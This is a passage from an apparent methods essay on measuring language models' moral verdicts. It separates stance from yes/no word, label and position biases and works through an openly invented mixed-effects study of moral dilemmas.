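| The word "yes" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The first option | yes | no | yes | no |
| Affirming | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Asking the opposite question identifies the first model, and reversing the order identifies the third. The second and fourth rows are still identical, because answering "yes" means both producing that word and affirming what was asked.

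### Flip pairs

Huang designed a set of question forms, called a crossed battery, to separate these influences. In each of the twenty dilemmas, one option does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and the other keeps the rule. Huang ran ten models with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations.

The basic unit is a flip pair, two forms of a question that differ in one respect, such as "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE". Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the greater-good course when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the same probability when "no" endorses it. Then:

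z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The symmetric part, z, estimates the model's stance on a scale from −1 to 1. A pull towards "yes" raises p₊ and lowers p₋, so it largely cancels when the two are added. The antisymmetric part, b, estimates this pull, because a stance moves both probabilities in the same direction and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

The same formulas work for condemnation. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you condemn what the cyclist did?" 40% of the time and "no" to "Do you approve of it?" 90% of the time. Then z is 0.3, which corresponds to condemning 65% of the time on average, and b is −0.5, which shows a strong pull towards "no". A tester would call the model lenient after asking only the first question, but severe after asking only the second.

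If "yes" always comes first, b still mixes the pull of the word with the pull of the position. Huang therefore measured it in both printing orders. With d₁ for the value when "yes" comes first and d₂ for the value when "no" does:

word pull = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

position pull = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

The two pulls add up to d₁, which is what the usual test with "yes" printed first would report.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, d₁ was −0.91, the largest in magnitude in the study. The model answered "yes" less than 5% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The word contributed −0.70 and the position −0.21, so the model tended to choose "no" and the option printed last. When "no" came first, these two effects opposed each other, and "yes" rose to about a quarter of the answers. The exact sizes are uncertain because many replies were not a readable "yes" or "no", and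 only 43% of the planned sets of four answers were complete.

A model that neither approves nor opposes could truthfully answer "no" to both questions. Huang codes the questions as opposites, an assumption that yes-or-no data can't fully test. Other results from the battery make neutrality an unlikely explanation for Sonnet 4.5's answers. The first comes from a test in which Huang removed the words "yes" and "no".

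### Neutral labels

In a third set of forms, the model answers with "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the other way round. Crossing approve or oppose, the meaning of the letters and the printing order gives eight forms. Score each answer Y as 1 if it affirms the question and −1 if it denies it. Let V be 1 for "approve" and −1 for "oppose", L be 1 if "A" means yes and −1 if it means no, and O be 1 if the affirming option comes first and −1 if it comes second. Four averages over the eight forms then give four separate effects:

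stance = average of V × Y

label pull = average of L × Y

position pull = average of O × Y

verdict attachment = average of Y

In each average, each of the other three effects is positive in four forms and negative in the other four, so it cancels. Verdict attachment is the tendency to affirm regardless of what the question proposes or which letter or position stands for affirming.

Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was only 0.04, with an interval that includes zero. It did not go on denying both questions once letters replaced the words, as a neutral model would have. (Here too, many answers were missing, and the estimate rests on 11 dilemmas.)

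GPT-5.6 Luna shows the opposite pattern. With reasoning off, its result on the usual test was −0.08, close enough to zero to seem unbiased. With letters, its verdict attachment was 0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), the largest in the study. It affirmed 71% of the time, although any consistent stance would give 50%. The effect also appeared at all three levels of reasoning with numerals, plus and minus signs, Chinese words for yes and no, and the phrases "I do" and "I do not".

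Huang treats this as a bias that the usual test conceals. The test could conceal it only if something else cancelled it, because the word pull in a yes-or-no question already includes any tendency to affirm. Luna's word pull was −0.03, so a pull of roughly −0.45 towards the word "no" would have to offset the attachment. With "I do" and "I do not" as labels, however, Luna's pull was towards "I do". The tendency to affirm may arise mainly when the model has to translate its verdict into a code.

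The result also depends on how the tester reverses the question. Huang repeated the battery with questions about the two courses of action in place of "approve" and "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that include zero, and a word pull of −0.29 towards "no" appeared. The figure of 0.42 therefore describes how Luna answers questions about approving and opposing, and may not apply to other wordings.

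Reasoning changes these pulls unevenly. Sonnet 4.5's result on the usual test moved from −0.91 to −0.22 when it could reason. As Luna's reasoning effort increased, its result on that test hardly changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22. Luna's change would not have been visible from the usual test alone.

Every configuration had at least one detectable form effect, but some of these effects were tiny. After correcting for the number of tests and ignoring effects below 0.05, Huang still found a form effect in 20 of the 23 configurations.

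### The graded ruler and free text

Huang also needed an estimate of stance that didn't rely on yes-or-no answers. With the graded ruler, models rate how acceptable each course of action is. Its 24 forms combine two scales (0–10 and 0–100), two scale directions, three wordings and the two courses. Huang rescales the ratings to 0–1, then subtracts the average for the rule-keeping course from the average for the greater-good course. For example, ratings of 0.3 for killing one person to save others and 0.8 for refusing give a score of −0.5. A tendency to pick high numbers cancels out because it raises both ratings and the scale runs in both directions.

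Equivalent forms of the ruler typically differed by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas the yes-or-no effects reached 0.9. Random variation between repeats of the same form explained only about a tenth of the variation across forms in the median configuration, and 40% of repeated ratings were identical. Repeating one form many times therefore does little to average out its bias.

The last method has no answer options. The model states in its own words what it would do, and two other language models from different developers classify each statement. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 statements. They agreed on which course the model had chosen in all 22,471 statements that both classified as a decision, and their 159 disagreements were all about whether the model had made a decision. The models nearly always chose a course even though they were free not to, so they are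 probably not neutral. This is further evidence against neutrality as the explanation of the double "no".

In the median configuration, the free-text decisions correlated 0.87 with the ruler scores across dilemmas, and equally well with the stances from the balanced yes-or-no questions. This agreement is the best evidence in the study that the models have stances that don't depend on the form of the question. It also makes differences between models more credible. In a dilemma labelled "Rwanda", Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.99 on the ruler, while the other models averaged about −0.67. The form of the question probably doesn't explain this difference, because Gemini's explanations and free-text answers favoured the same course as its ratings.

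The ruler is still an imperfect standard. A model may have to choose between two courses it finds acceptable, and the ruler can't detect a bias that all 24 forms share.

### Form features in the explanatory model

To include these effects in an explanatory model, the analyst codes each form feature by the verdict it favours:

logit P(condemn) = stance + w₁ · word + w₂ · affirming + w₃ · label + w₄ · order

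The stance includes all the terms in the earlier equations: the respondent's θ, the moral features and the item error. Each form feature is 1 if it favours condemning, −1 if it favours excusing and 0 if it is absent.

| Form (options in printed order) | Word "yes" | Affirming | Label "A" | First position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong? yes, no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong? no, yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
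| Acceptable? yes, no | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Acceptable? no, yes | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong? A = yes, B = no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong? A = no, B = yes | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong? B = yes, A = no | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Coding whether "yes" comes first would hide the position effect in a balanced test. A respondent who favors the first option condemns more often when "yes" comes first after "wrong?" and less often when it comes first after "acceptable?". The two changes cancel, so the estimated weight would be close to zero even for a respondent who strongly favors the first option.

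In the first four rows, the columns for the word and for affirming are identical, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. The same is true of the columns for label and position in the fifth and sixth rows, and only the last row separates them.

Each of these weights needs a random slope because the weights differ between models in direction as well as strength. The word pull was −0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 but 0.18 for GPT-5.4 mini at low reasoning effort. A single shared weight would correct some respondents in the wrong direction and so bias the estimates of how readily they condemn.

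### Saturation

A form effect can go undetected in a test of clear-cut cases, because a fixed weight in log-odds hardly changes a probability already near 0 or 100%. For example, the word "yes" could have a weight of one logit, adding 1 to the log-odds of condemning when "yes" condemns and subtracting 1 when "no" condemns.

| Stance in log-odds | "No" condemns | "Yes" condemns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
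| 0 | 27% | 73% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 73% | 95% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 95% | 99% | 0.04 |

Huang calls this saturation and accounts for it by fitting a curve to each model's answers across the dilemmas:

p₊ = σ((ruler score + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((ruler score − m) / s)

As before, σ converts log-odds into a probability, and s is the model's decisiveness, where smaller means more decisive. The pull, m, is in the ruler's units, and m/s is the pull in log-odds.

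Three configurations with results near zero on the usual test differ considerably. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 mini was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where any pull would have been easy to see, and its fitted word pull was only −0.03. It still had a verdict attachment of 0.22 with letters. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas, too few for a precise estimate, but the fit suggests a pull of 1.2 logits towards "no", partly offset by a pull of 0.4 towards the first option. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning switched so abruptly from one verdict to the other that the data barely limit the estimate of its susceptibility.

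The fits also show that Claude Haiku 4.5 became more decisive when it could reason, while the word's pull in log-odds hardly changed, going from −1.11 to −1.21. In probabilities, the pull weakened from −0.40 to −0.28, and m fell by 59%, because fewer dilemmas were close enough for the word to tip the answer. An explanatory model in log-odds would therefore show a stable form weight and steeper effects of the moral features, rather than a reduction in bias.

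Saturation also biases results when testers balance their forms and then average the percentages. If the stance is 1 logit and the pull is 3, the respondent condemns 98% of the time in one form and 12% in the other. The average is 55%, which converts back to a stance of only 0.2 logits. Averaging percentages across balanced forms therefore gives the correct direction of the stance but understates its size and the weight of every moral feature. Averaging in log-odds, or fitting the pull as a term in the model, recovers the stance of 1 logit.

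Huang tested whether the fitted values carry over to new cases by predicting Haiku's answers to ten new dilemmas before reading them. The predicted average pull was −0.44 for the word (observed: −0.49) and −0.37 for the position (observed: −0.32). Predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position pull better. These results weakly support treating m and s as lasting properties of a model.

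### Trait and response bias

The same arithmetic can separate a trait from a response bias when many models answer one questionnaire. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used personality scales that contain both ordinary and reversed items. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is an ordinary item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, they estimate:

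trait = 3 + (ordinary average − reversed average) / 2

bias = (ordinary average + reversed average) / 2 − 3

A respondent who gives 4 and 2 has a trait score of 4 and no bias. One who gives 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. Huang calculates the stance as a sum, while Meyer and colleagues calculate the trait as a difference. The formulas differ only because Huang scores answers by the verdict they express and Meyer and colleagues score them by which end of the scale they are nearer.

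One study compared 56 language models with 20,993 people. If ρ is the correlation across respondents between their average answers to ordinary items and to reversed items, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and 0.68 among language models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across the five personality dimensions, the share was 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models.

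Biased answers can look very reliable. Across 29 personality and risk measures, including choice tasks, the models' answers to different items correlated strongly (0.61 on average) when few or none of the items were reversed, but hardly at all when about half were. A moral questionnaire in which agreeing always means condemning would have the same flaw, so consistent answers would be weak evidence that it measured condemnation.

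These percentages shouldn't be applied to moral judgments, because the questionnaire measures personality, not verdicts on moral scenarios. They also describe differences between models, so the share of bias would be high even if training had given every model the same strong trait. A shared strong trait doesn't fit the results well, though, since most models' trait scores were near the midpoint. The percentages depend on the sample too, in which 46 of the 56 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Their average bias was 0.48, compared with 0.23 for the ten proprietary models and 0.09 for the average person.

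### Instructions, symbols and the word "no"

The effect of form is easier to judge when the same experiment also varies something that ought to matter. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) asked language models to answer personality questionnaires as five different characters. They crossed the characters with five equivalent versions each of the character description, the instructions, the item wording and the option symbols, giving 3,125 prompts per item. They divided the variation explained by the four form components by the variation explained by form and character together.

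This share exceeded 50% for many items, including some in the largest models. The instructions and the option symbols (such as numerals or letters) usually affected the answers more than rewording the item or the character did. A tester who paraphrases every moral scenario but keeps the same instruction and set of symbols may therefore be varying the part of the form that affects the answers less.

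The result is limited to 13 open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The share of variation explained by character also depends on which characters are chosen, because five similar ones would differ less in their effects. Low sensitivity isn't always a good sign. The smallest Llama model hardly reacted to some changes because it failed to process the changed part of the prompt.

The coding of answers matters because a model may favour a word regardless of the verdict it expresses. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five language models about legal texts, first with two named options and then with yes-or-no questions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". In English, the models answered "no" more often than they had chosen the corresponding named option, and Braun concludes that they favour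 "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

However, Braun wrongly compares "no" answers to "Do you disagree?" with how often the model chose the second option. Answering "no" means accepting the first. Treating "agree" and "disagree" as a flip pair avoids the problem. The table applies Huang's formula to Braun's counts for English.

| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | b |
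|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

A consistent model's two percentages would add up to 100. For four of the five models they add up to much more, so these models lean towards "yes" on this pair of questions, while GPT-4o leans neither way. Since "yes" always came first in the answer instruction, the lean could come from the word or from its position. Braun's models and tasks differ from those of Cheung and colleagues, so both results can be right, but Braun's counts don't support a general bias towards "no".

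### Social nudges

A prompt can also openly push a model towards a verdict. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine language models that experts or most people favoured one of two answers, without giving a reason. Across 972,000 responses, they measured how often models corrected a wrong answer when nudged towards the one the benchmark counts as correct, and how often models abandoned a correct answer when nudged away from it.

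On factual questions, strong helpful nudges worked 40% of the time and misleading ones 32%, and the ratio of helpful to misleading success rates averaged 1.58 across models. On moral questions, both worked about 37% of the time, and the ratio averaged 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

This conclusion is doubtful because the models' accuracy on the moral questions averaged 50.3% before any nudge, which is about what guessing would give. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, the distinction between "helpful" and "misleading" nudges is arbitrary for that model, and a ratio near 1 is expected. Kim and Flanigan found the same vulnerability to misleading nudges on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, but that agreement could come from a shared preference for one answer letter. Each letter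 was correct half the time, so models that mostly chose "A" would agree with one another and still score about 50%.

The nudges clearly changed many moral answers, and an explanatory model could measure the size of the effect without an answer key. The analyst would code a nudge as 1 if it favours condemning and −1 if it favours excusing, and give it a random slope. Models could differ widely, since misleading nudges overturned 13% of GPT-4o's right answers on moral questions and 68% of GPT-4o mini's. Unlike the printing order, expert opinion could be a legitimate reason to reconsider, so a weight above zero isn't necessarily a fault.

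### What only the design can separate

After collecting the data, an analyst can correct for saturation, uneven numbers of answers and differences between respondents, but can't separate two influences that always occurred together. Because the grave harms were all killings, for example, the analyst can't separate the effect of a harm's severity from the effect of its being a killing.

| To separate | The tester must |
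|---|---|
| Stance from a pull towards "yes" | Ask about each item in both directions |
| The word "yes" from the first position | Print the options in both orders |
| The word "yes" from affirming | Use neutral labels and switch their meanings |
| The label "A" from the first position | Print "B" first in half the forms |
| A small pull from saturation | Include items on which the respondent is undecided |
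| A form effect from a change in the model | Collect all forms over the same period |

A tester who wants to measure only the model's stance can use a simpler design. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks which of two situations is morally worse and presents each pair in both orders. Reversing the pair also switches the labels "1" and "2", so the effects of position and label can't be separated, but their combined effect largely cancels out across the two orders. The question doesn't ask for a "yes" or for agreement with a statement. However, it only ranks the two situations, and a model may condemn both or neither.

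Testers need to collect all forms together because a model's answers can change over time. Huang found that an order effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by about half (from −0.18 to −0.09) between June and August 2026 under the same model name and settings, while the contrast between "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.27. If a tester had used one printing order in June and the other in August, the change would have looked like part of the order effect. Huang collected the forms one after another and so can't fully rule out this kind of mixing.

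Missing answers can also unbalance a crossed design. For Sonnet 4.6 with maximum reasoning, the program that read the replies rejected 35% of the yes-or-no answers. It rejected more of them when the question said "oppose" and when the model's stance was weak, which left the remaining answers unbalanced. The replies had been saved, and all but one of the 2,400 rejected answers was a readable "yes" or "no" with extra punctuation. For Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, a second reading recovered none of the 1,314 missing answers, and no later analysis can show which verdicts they would have contained.

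## A complete model worked through

A single equation can include moral features, form features, random slopes and error terms. Existing studies include only some of these. Sauter and Schirmer's model of their human survey has no form features or random slopes, and Huang didn't predict stances from features of the dilemmas. The study below and all its results are therefore invented.

### The study

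The tester writes twelve stories. In one, a house-sitter either injures the owner's dog or reveals a secret the owner confided. The house-sitter acts by accident or on purpose, and the consequences are slight or serious. Crossing norm type, severity and intention gives eight versions of each story, for a total of 96 items.

The answer options are always "wrong" and "acceptable", with the labels "A" and "B". Three form features vary: which option comes first, which one is labeled "A", and whether the question asks if the act was wrong or if it was acceptable. Crossing them gives eight forms. Twenty language models answer every item in every form five times, each time in a new conversation, for a total of 12 × 8 × 8 × 20 × 5 = 76,800 answers.

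Test designers call attributes that should affect an item's difficulty "radicals", and surface characteristics that they assume don't affect it "incidentals" (Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck, 2026, *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space*). Intention is a radical here, while the dog and the printing order are incidentals. Because every respondent sees every story in every form, the analyst can test whether the incidentals have an effect. If each respondent had its own stories, a respondent might seem harsh only because it received harsher material.

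### The equation

logit P(respondent r condemns item i of story s) =

θᵣ + w₀ + Σₖ (wₖ + uₖᵣ) · mₖ + Σⱼ (hⱼ + tⱼᵣ) · fⱼ + Σₖⱼ cₖⱼ · mₖ · fⱼ + Sₛ + εᵢ

The three moral features are m₁ to m₃ and the three form features are f₁ to f₃. A moral feature is ½ for bodily harm, serious consequences or a deliberate act, and −½ otherwise. A form feature is ½ if it favours condemning and −½ if it favours excusing, so each weight is the full change in log-odds when a feature switches. (With the codes of 1 and −1 used earlier for form features, the weights would be half as large.)

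| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θᵣ | How much more readily respondent r condemns than the average respondent |
| w₀ | The average log-odds of condemnation over all items and forms |
| wₖ and uₖᵣ | The average weight of moral feature k, and respondent r's deviation from it |
| hⱼ and tⱼᵣ | The average weight of form feature j, and respondent r's deviation from it |
| cₖⱼ | How much the weight of moral feature k changes with form feature j |
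| Sₛ | Whatever makes respondents condemn all eight versions of a story more or less often |
| εᵢ | Whatever is peculiar to one item |

The full model takes one long line in lme4, which reads the answers as counts out of five:

`cbind(wrong, acceptable) ~ (norm + severity + intention) * (first + label + question) + (1 + norm + severity + intention + first + label + question || respondent) + (1 | story) + (1 | item) + (1 | respondent:item)`

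The star adds the nine products of a moral feature and a form feature. The double bar sets the correlations between the random slopes to zero, so the model has seven variances to estimate from twenty respondents instead of 28 variances and correlations. The last term, recommended earlier for repeated answers, accounts for any respondent's peculiar reaction to a particular item.

Counting answers out of five assumes that the repeats are interchangeable. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested a similar assumption on language models' answers to moral dilemmas. A model that let the effect of repetition vary by dilemma fitted clearly better than one with only a random intercept for each dilemma (χ² = 110.5). An analyst who finds the same should keep the five answers separate and add the repeat number as a feature.

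### Four fits

The analyst fits the model in four steps. The first includes only the intercept and the random terms for respondents, stories, items and respondent-item pairs. The second adds the moral features, the third adds the form features and the nine products, and the fourth adds the random slopes.

| | No features | Moral features | Form features | Random slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of intention | | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
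| Weight of severity | | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Weight of norm type | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weight of "wrong" printed first | | | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weight of "wrong" labelled "A" | | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weight of asking "wrong?" | | | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Variance between items (S and ε) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Variance between respondents (θ) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Variance between respondent-item pairs | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

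The main result of the second step is that the variance between items drops from 2.0 to 0.6. Luo and Yang (2024), in *Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank*, define the explained share as the total variance minus the residual variance, divided by the total. Here it is (2.0 − 0.6) / 2.0, or 70%.

That would be a good result but not an extraordinary one. *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* reports that coded features explained 83% of the differences in difficulty between 18 reasoning puzzles. Luo and Yang simulated people taking adaptive tests and scored them using either estimated difficulties or difficulties predicted from features. Their fitted curve suggests that a test that needs about 22 items with estimated difficulties would need about 11 more when the features explain 70% of the differences,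 as here, and about 8 more when they explain 75%.

The analyst should add the story and item variances before calculating the share. They are 0.1 and 1.9 in the first fit and both 0.3 in the second, so the story variance appears to triple. The first estimate was too low because the model treated the eight versions of each story as random draws, which would make the story averages vary a good deal by chance. Every story has the same eight combinations, so this chance variation never occurs, and the model lowered its estimate of the story variance to compensate.

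The third step leaves the variance between items unchanged because every item appears in all eight forms. The form features explain differences between answers to the same item.

In the fourth step, the variance between respondent-item pairs halves because the slopes now explain much of it. The standard error of intention's weight rises from about 0.12 to about 0.22 because the model now treats the twenty respondents' intention weights as a sample of possible weights. Without any random terms, it would be about 0.02. *Using Multilevel Mediation Model to Measure the Contribution of Beliefs* warns that a model without random slopes can produce spurious effects. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* adds that the conclusions may hold only for the particular stimuli used if only the participants are random, and only for the particular participants if only the stimuli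 are random.

The intention weight also grows from 2.0 to 2.2, but only because the scale has changed. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* explains that a logistic model fixes the variance of the random part of each answer at π²/3, or about 3.29, so the rest of the scale stretches when new terms explain some of the variation that previously looked random. This does not affect the 70%, because the story and item terms already accounted for the differences between items in the first fit.

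To test whether a slope varies, the analyst compares the model's fit with and without that variation. The ordinary test is too cautious, and De Boeck and colleagues describe a correction that uses an equal mixture of two chi-square distributions. For one additional variance without correlations, this means halving the p-value. In their small simulation, however, the corrected test worked less well for variances than the ordinary test did for fixed weights, so a borderline result is not very reliable.

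### Where the variation lies

We can use the fourth fit to partition all the variation in log-odds. A balanced feature coded −½ and ½ contributes a quarter of its squared weight, and a random slope contributes a quarter of its variance. The standard deviations of the slopes are 0.8 for intention, 0.6 for severity and 0.4 for norm type. For the form features they are 1.0 for printing order, 0.8 for the question and 0.2 for the label.

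| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average weights of moral features | 1.67 | 41% |
| Unexplained differences between items | 0.72 | 18% |
| General readiness to condemn | 0.60 | 15% |
| Differences in form weights between respondents | 0.42 | 10% |
| Differences in moral weights between respondents | 0.29 | 7% |
| Respondent-item pairs | 0.20 | 5% |
| Average weights of form features | 0.14 | 3% |

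Form accounts for about 14% of the variation, and three quarters of that 14% comes from differences between respondents in their form weights. The average form weights account for only 3% of the variation, so an analyst who looked only at them would underestimate how much form matters.

The shares depend on the stories used. If the serious consequences were all deaths, severity would have a larger weight and every other share would shrink. The shares also depend on which sources of variance the denominator includes. The table leaves out the randomness of single answers, which has a variance of 3.29. Including it would reduce the share for the average moral weights from 41% to 23%. A published share is hard to interpret without knowing both the stories and the denominator.

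*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) applied a partition of this kind to real data. In the study, 16 language models rated school lessons with several prompts, and the ratings were compared with how much the pupils learned. The models largely shared the same error, and the choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of it. Small differences between respondents are therefore not evidence that their common pattern is a good one.

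### What different results would mean

In the invented results, the weights of all nine products of moral and form features are within 0.1 of zero. Intention therefore has a weight between 2.15 and 2.25 whichever option comes first, and the same holds when the label or the question changes. A tester hopes for this result because it means that the effect of intention doesn't depend on the form, even though the percentage of condemnations does.

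Suppose instead that the product of intention and printing order had a weight of −1.6. Intention would then have a weight of 1.4 when "wrong" comes first and 3.0 when it comes last. The average would still be 2.2, so the difference would not show up in a model without the product. Before concluding that printing order changes the effect of intention in particular, the analyst should check whether the weights of the other moral features change too. If the weight of severity were also about half as large when "wrong" comes first, the more likely explanation would be lower discrimination in that order.

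Large random slopes for form are a different problem, and the invented study has one. Printing order has an average weight of 0.6, but the weight varies across respondents with a standard deviation of 1.0, so about 27% of them would lean towards the option printed last. Real models differ in this way too. In Huang's yes-or-no questions, both Gemini configurations favoured the first option, while every sizable position effect among the Claude configurations was towards the last.

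Respondent J has a θ of −0.5, an intention weight of 1.4, a printing-order weight of 1.6 and otherwise average weights. J reads a story about deliberate, serious bodily harm. The story has no error of its own, and the average log-odds w₀ are zero. If the question asks whether the act was wrong and "wrong" has the label "A", J condemns the act 85% of the time when "wrong" comes first and 54% when it comes last. If the harm is accidental and "wrong" still comes first, the figure falls from 85% to 59%. Printing order therefore changes J's verdicts slightly more than intention does. Ranking respondents from a single form would misplace J badly, but the balanced forms cancel the effect of printing order on θ.

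Large item error would mean that the moral features leave out much of what determines the verdicts. If the variance between items fell only from 2.0 to 1.6, the features would explain 20% of it. The weight of intention could still be well above zero, but it would be a poor guide to the verdict on any particular story. Perhaps the deliberate versions also differ in carelessness or motive, or intention matters more in some stories than in others. Modeling the second possibility requires a random slope for intention across stories, although twelve stories give only a rough estimate of its variance.

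On missing features, *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out that the explanation is "only as complete as the expert's list". It instead has a language model propose why some questions are harder, then tests each proposal on held-out questions. An analyst could do the same with the stories that have the largest errors. A proposal from the house-sitter story would need to be tested on other stories.

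### Predicting what the model has not seen

A model with this many terms can fit its own data well by chance. The analyst can guard against this by leaving out part of the data, refitting the model and predicting the missing answers. Log loss is a suitable score. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer that occurred, and lower is better. A correct forecast with 90% confidence scores 0.11, and a 50% forecast scores 0.69 whichever answer occurs.

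To test predictions for new stories, the analyst leaves out all eight versions of one story, fits the model to the other eleven stories, and repeats this for each story. Leaving out single items would make the test too easy, because the model could learn from the other seven versions whether people generally condemn the house-sitter. A new story's story and item errors are unknown and have a combined standard deviation of about 0.85, so where the model predicts 80% for an average respondent, the true figure will typically lie between 63% and 90%. Differences between versions of the new story are easier to predict because the story error affects all versions equally. The features should explain about 82% of those differences.

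If the effects of the three form features add up, a held-out eighth combination is easy to predict from the other seven. A new kind of form, such as a free-text verdict, is harder because it has no estimated form weight, so the analyst can't predict the overall rate of condemnation. The moral weights should still carry over. If intention had a weight of 2.2 in the original forms but 0.5 in free text, the original result would describe a reaction to multiple-choice questions.

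For a held-out respondent, the model has no estimates of θ or the slopes and can only use the averages. Its predictions may then be little better than guessing the overall mean. In Bulut's analysis of coding agents, when both the language model and the scaffold were new, predictions of an agent's success rate missed by 11.7 percentage points on average, compared with 11.8 for guessing the mean. In a more useful test, the new respondent answers two stories, and the analyst uses those answers to estimate its θ and slopes and predict its verdicts on the other ten. If several respondents come from one developer, the analyst should hold them out together, since having a similar respondent in the fitted data would make prediction easier.

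Having few respondents also makes the estimates of uncertainty less reliable. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends defining the unit of analysis in advance and, when there are few clusters, using bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses. A simple sensitivity analysis here is to drop each respondent in turn and see how much the weight of intention changes.

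### Shuffled features and surface features

Even meaningless features explain some of the variation in item thresholds. In *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017) replaced the experts' feature tables for a listening test and a reading test with random zeros and ones, generating a thousand tables for each proportion of ones they tried. The thresholds rebuilt from random features still correlated with the Rasch thresholds at 0.50 to 0.55 on average. They propose that a real feature table should beat 95% of the random ones. The listening test's table passed with a correlation of 0.85, and the reading test's narrowly failed with 0.72.

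Most of that chance correlation comes from having many features and few items. On average, random features explain roughly K/(I − 1) of the variance between items, where K is the number of features and I is the number of items. For the listening test, with six features and 23 items, this is 27%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. In the invented study it is 3/95, or about 3%, so an explained share of 70% would easily pass the test. The test is more informative for norm type, which alone explains only 2% of the variance. The analyst would shuffle the norm-type codes among the eight versions within each story, leave the other features unchanged, refit the model many times and compare the real weight of 0.4 with the weights from the shuffled data.

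The moral features may predict the verdicts better than random numbers only because of differences in wording. The deliberate versions may be a few words longer, or the serious injuries may have harder names. A surface-only baseline checks for this by predicting the verdicts from just word count and a readability score. Suppose that in held-out stories the surface features explain 10% of the variance between items, the moral features 66%, and both together 67%. Length and readability would then add almost nothing to the moral features. If the surface features alone explained 55%, the analyst would need new versions of equal length before drawing any conclusion about intention.

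In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) ran this comparison on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge. The baseline of word count and readability explained 0.9% of the differences in difficulty on held-out questions, while nine features of the question's structure and vocabulary explained 3.3%. The subject label alone, such as biology or law, explained 13.5%. If a moral benchmark used different stories for each norm, a respondent's reaction to the topic could similarly be mistaken for a reaction to the norm. Using every story in all eight versions prevents this.

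### When intention and printing order coincide

Suppose a programming error prints "wrong" first in every deliberate version and last in every accidental one. The columns for intention and printing order are then identical. This violates De Boeck and colleagues' condition that the table of features must have full rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. As in the example where every grave harm was a killing, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 2.8 here.

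| Weights of intention and printing order | Accident, "wrong" last | Deliberate, "wrong" first | *Never asked:* deliberate, "wrong" last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 and 0.6 | 20% | 80% | 69% |
| 2.8 and 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 0 and 2.8 | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The three rows describe respondents that give intention a large weight, an even larger one, or none at all, but they predict the same answers to every question the tester asked. Adding the product of the two features doesn't help, because it equals ¼ in every row of the data and so its effect can't be separated from the intercept. The random slopes can't be separated from each other either. Respondent J, with weights of 1.4 and 1.6, would look the same as a respondent with a weight of 3.0 on intention and 0 on printing order.

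Most of the tests above would not detect the error. The model would predict held-out stories well, because their deliberate versions also have "wrong" first. The combined feature would easily outperform shuffled codes, and word count and readability would explain no more than before. Only a held-out form can reveal the problem. If the tester asks about a few deliberate acts with "wrong" last and the rate of condemnation falls from 80% to 20%, printing order explains the entire supposed effect of intention.

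## Explanatory models already fitted to AI systems

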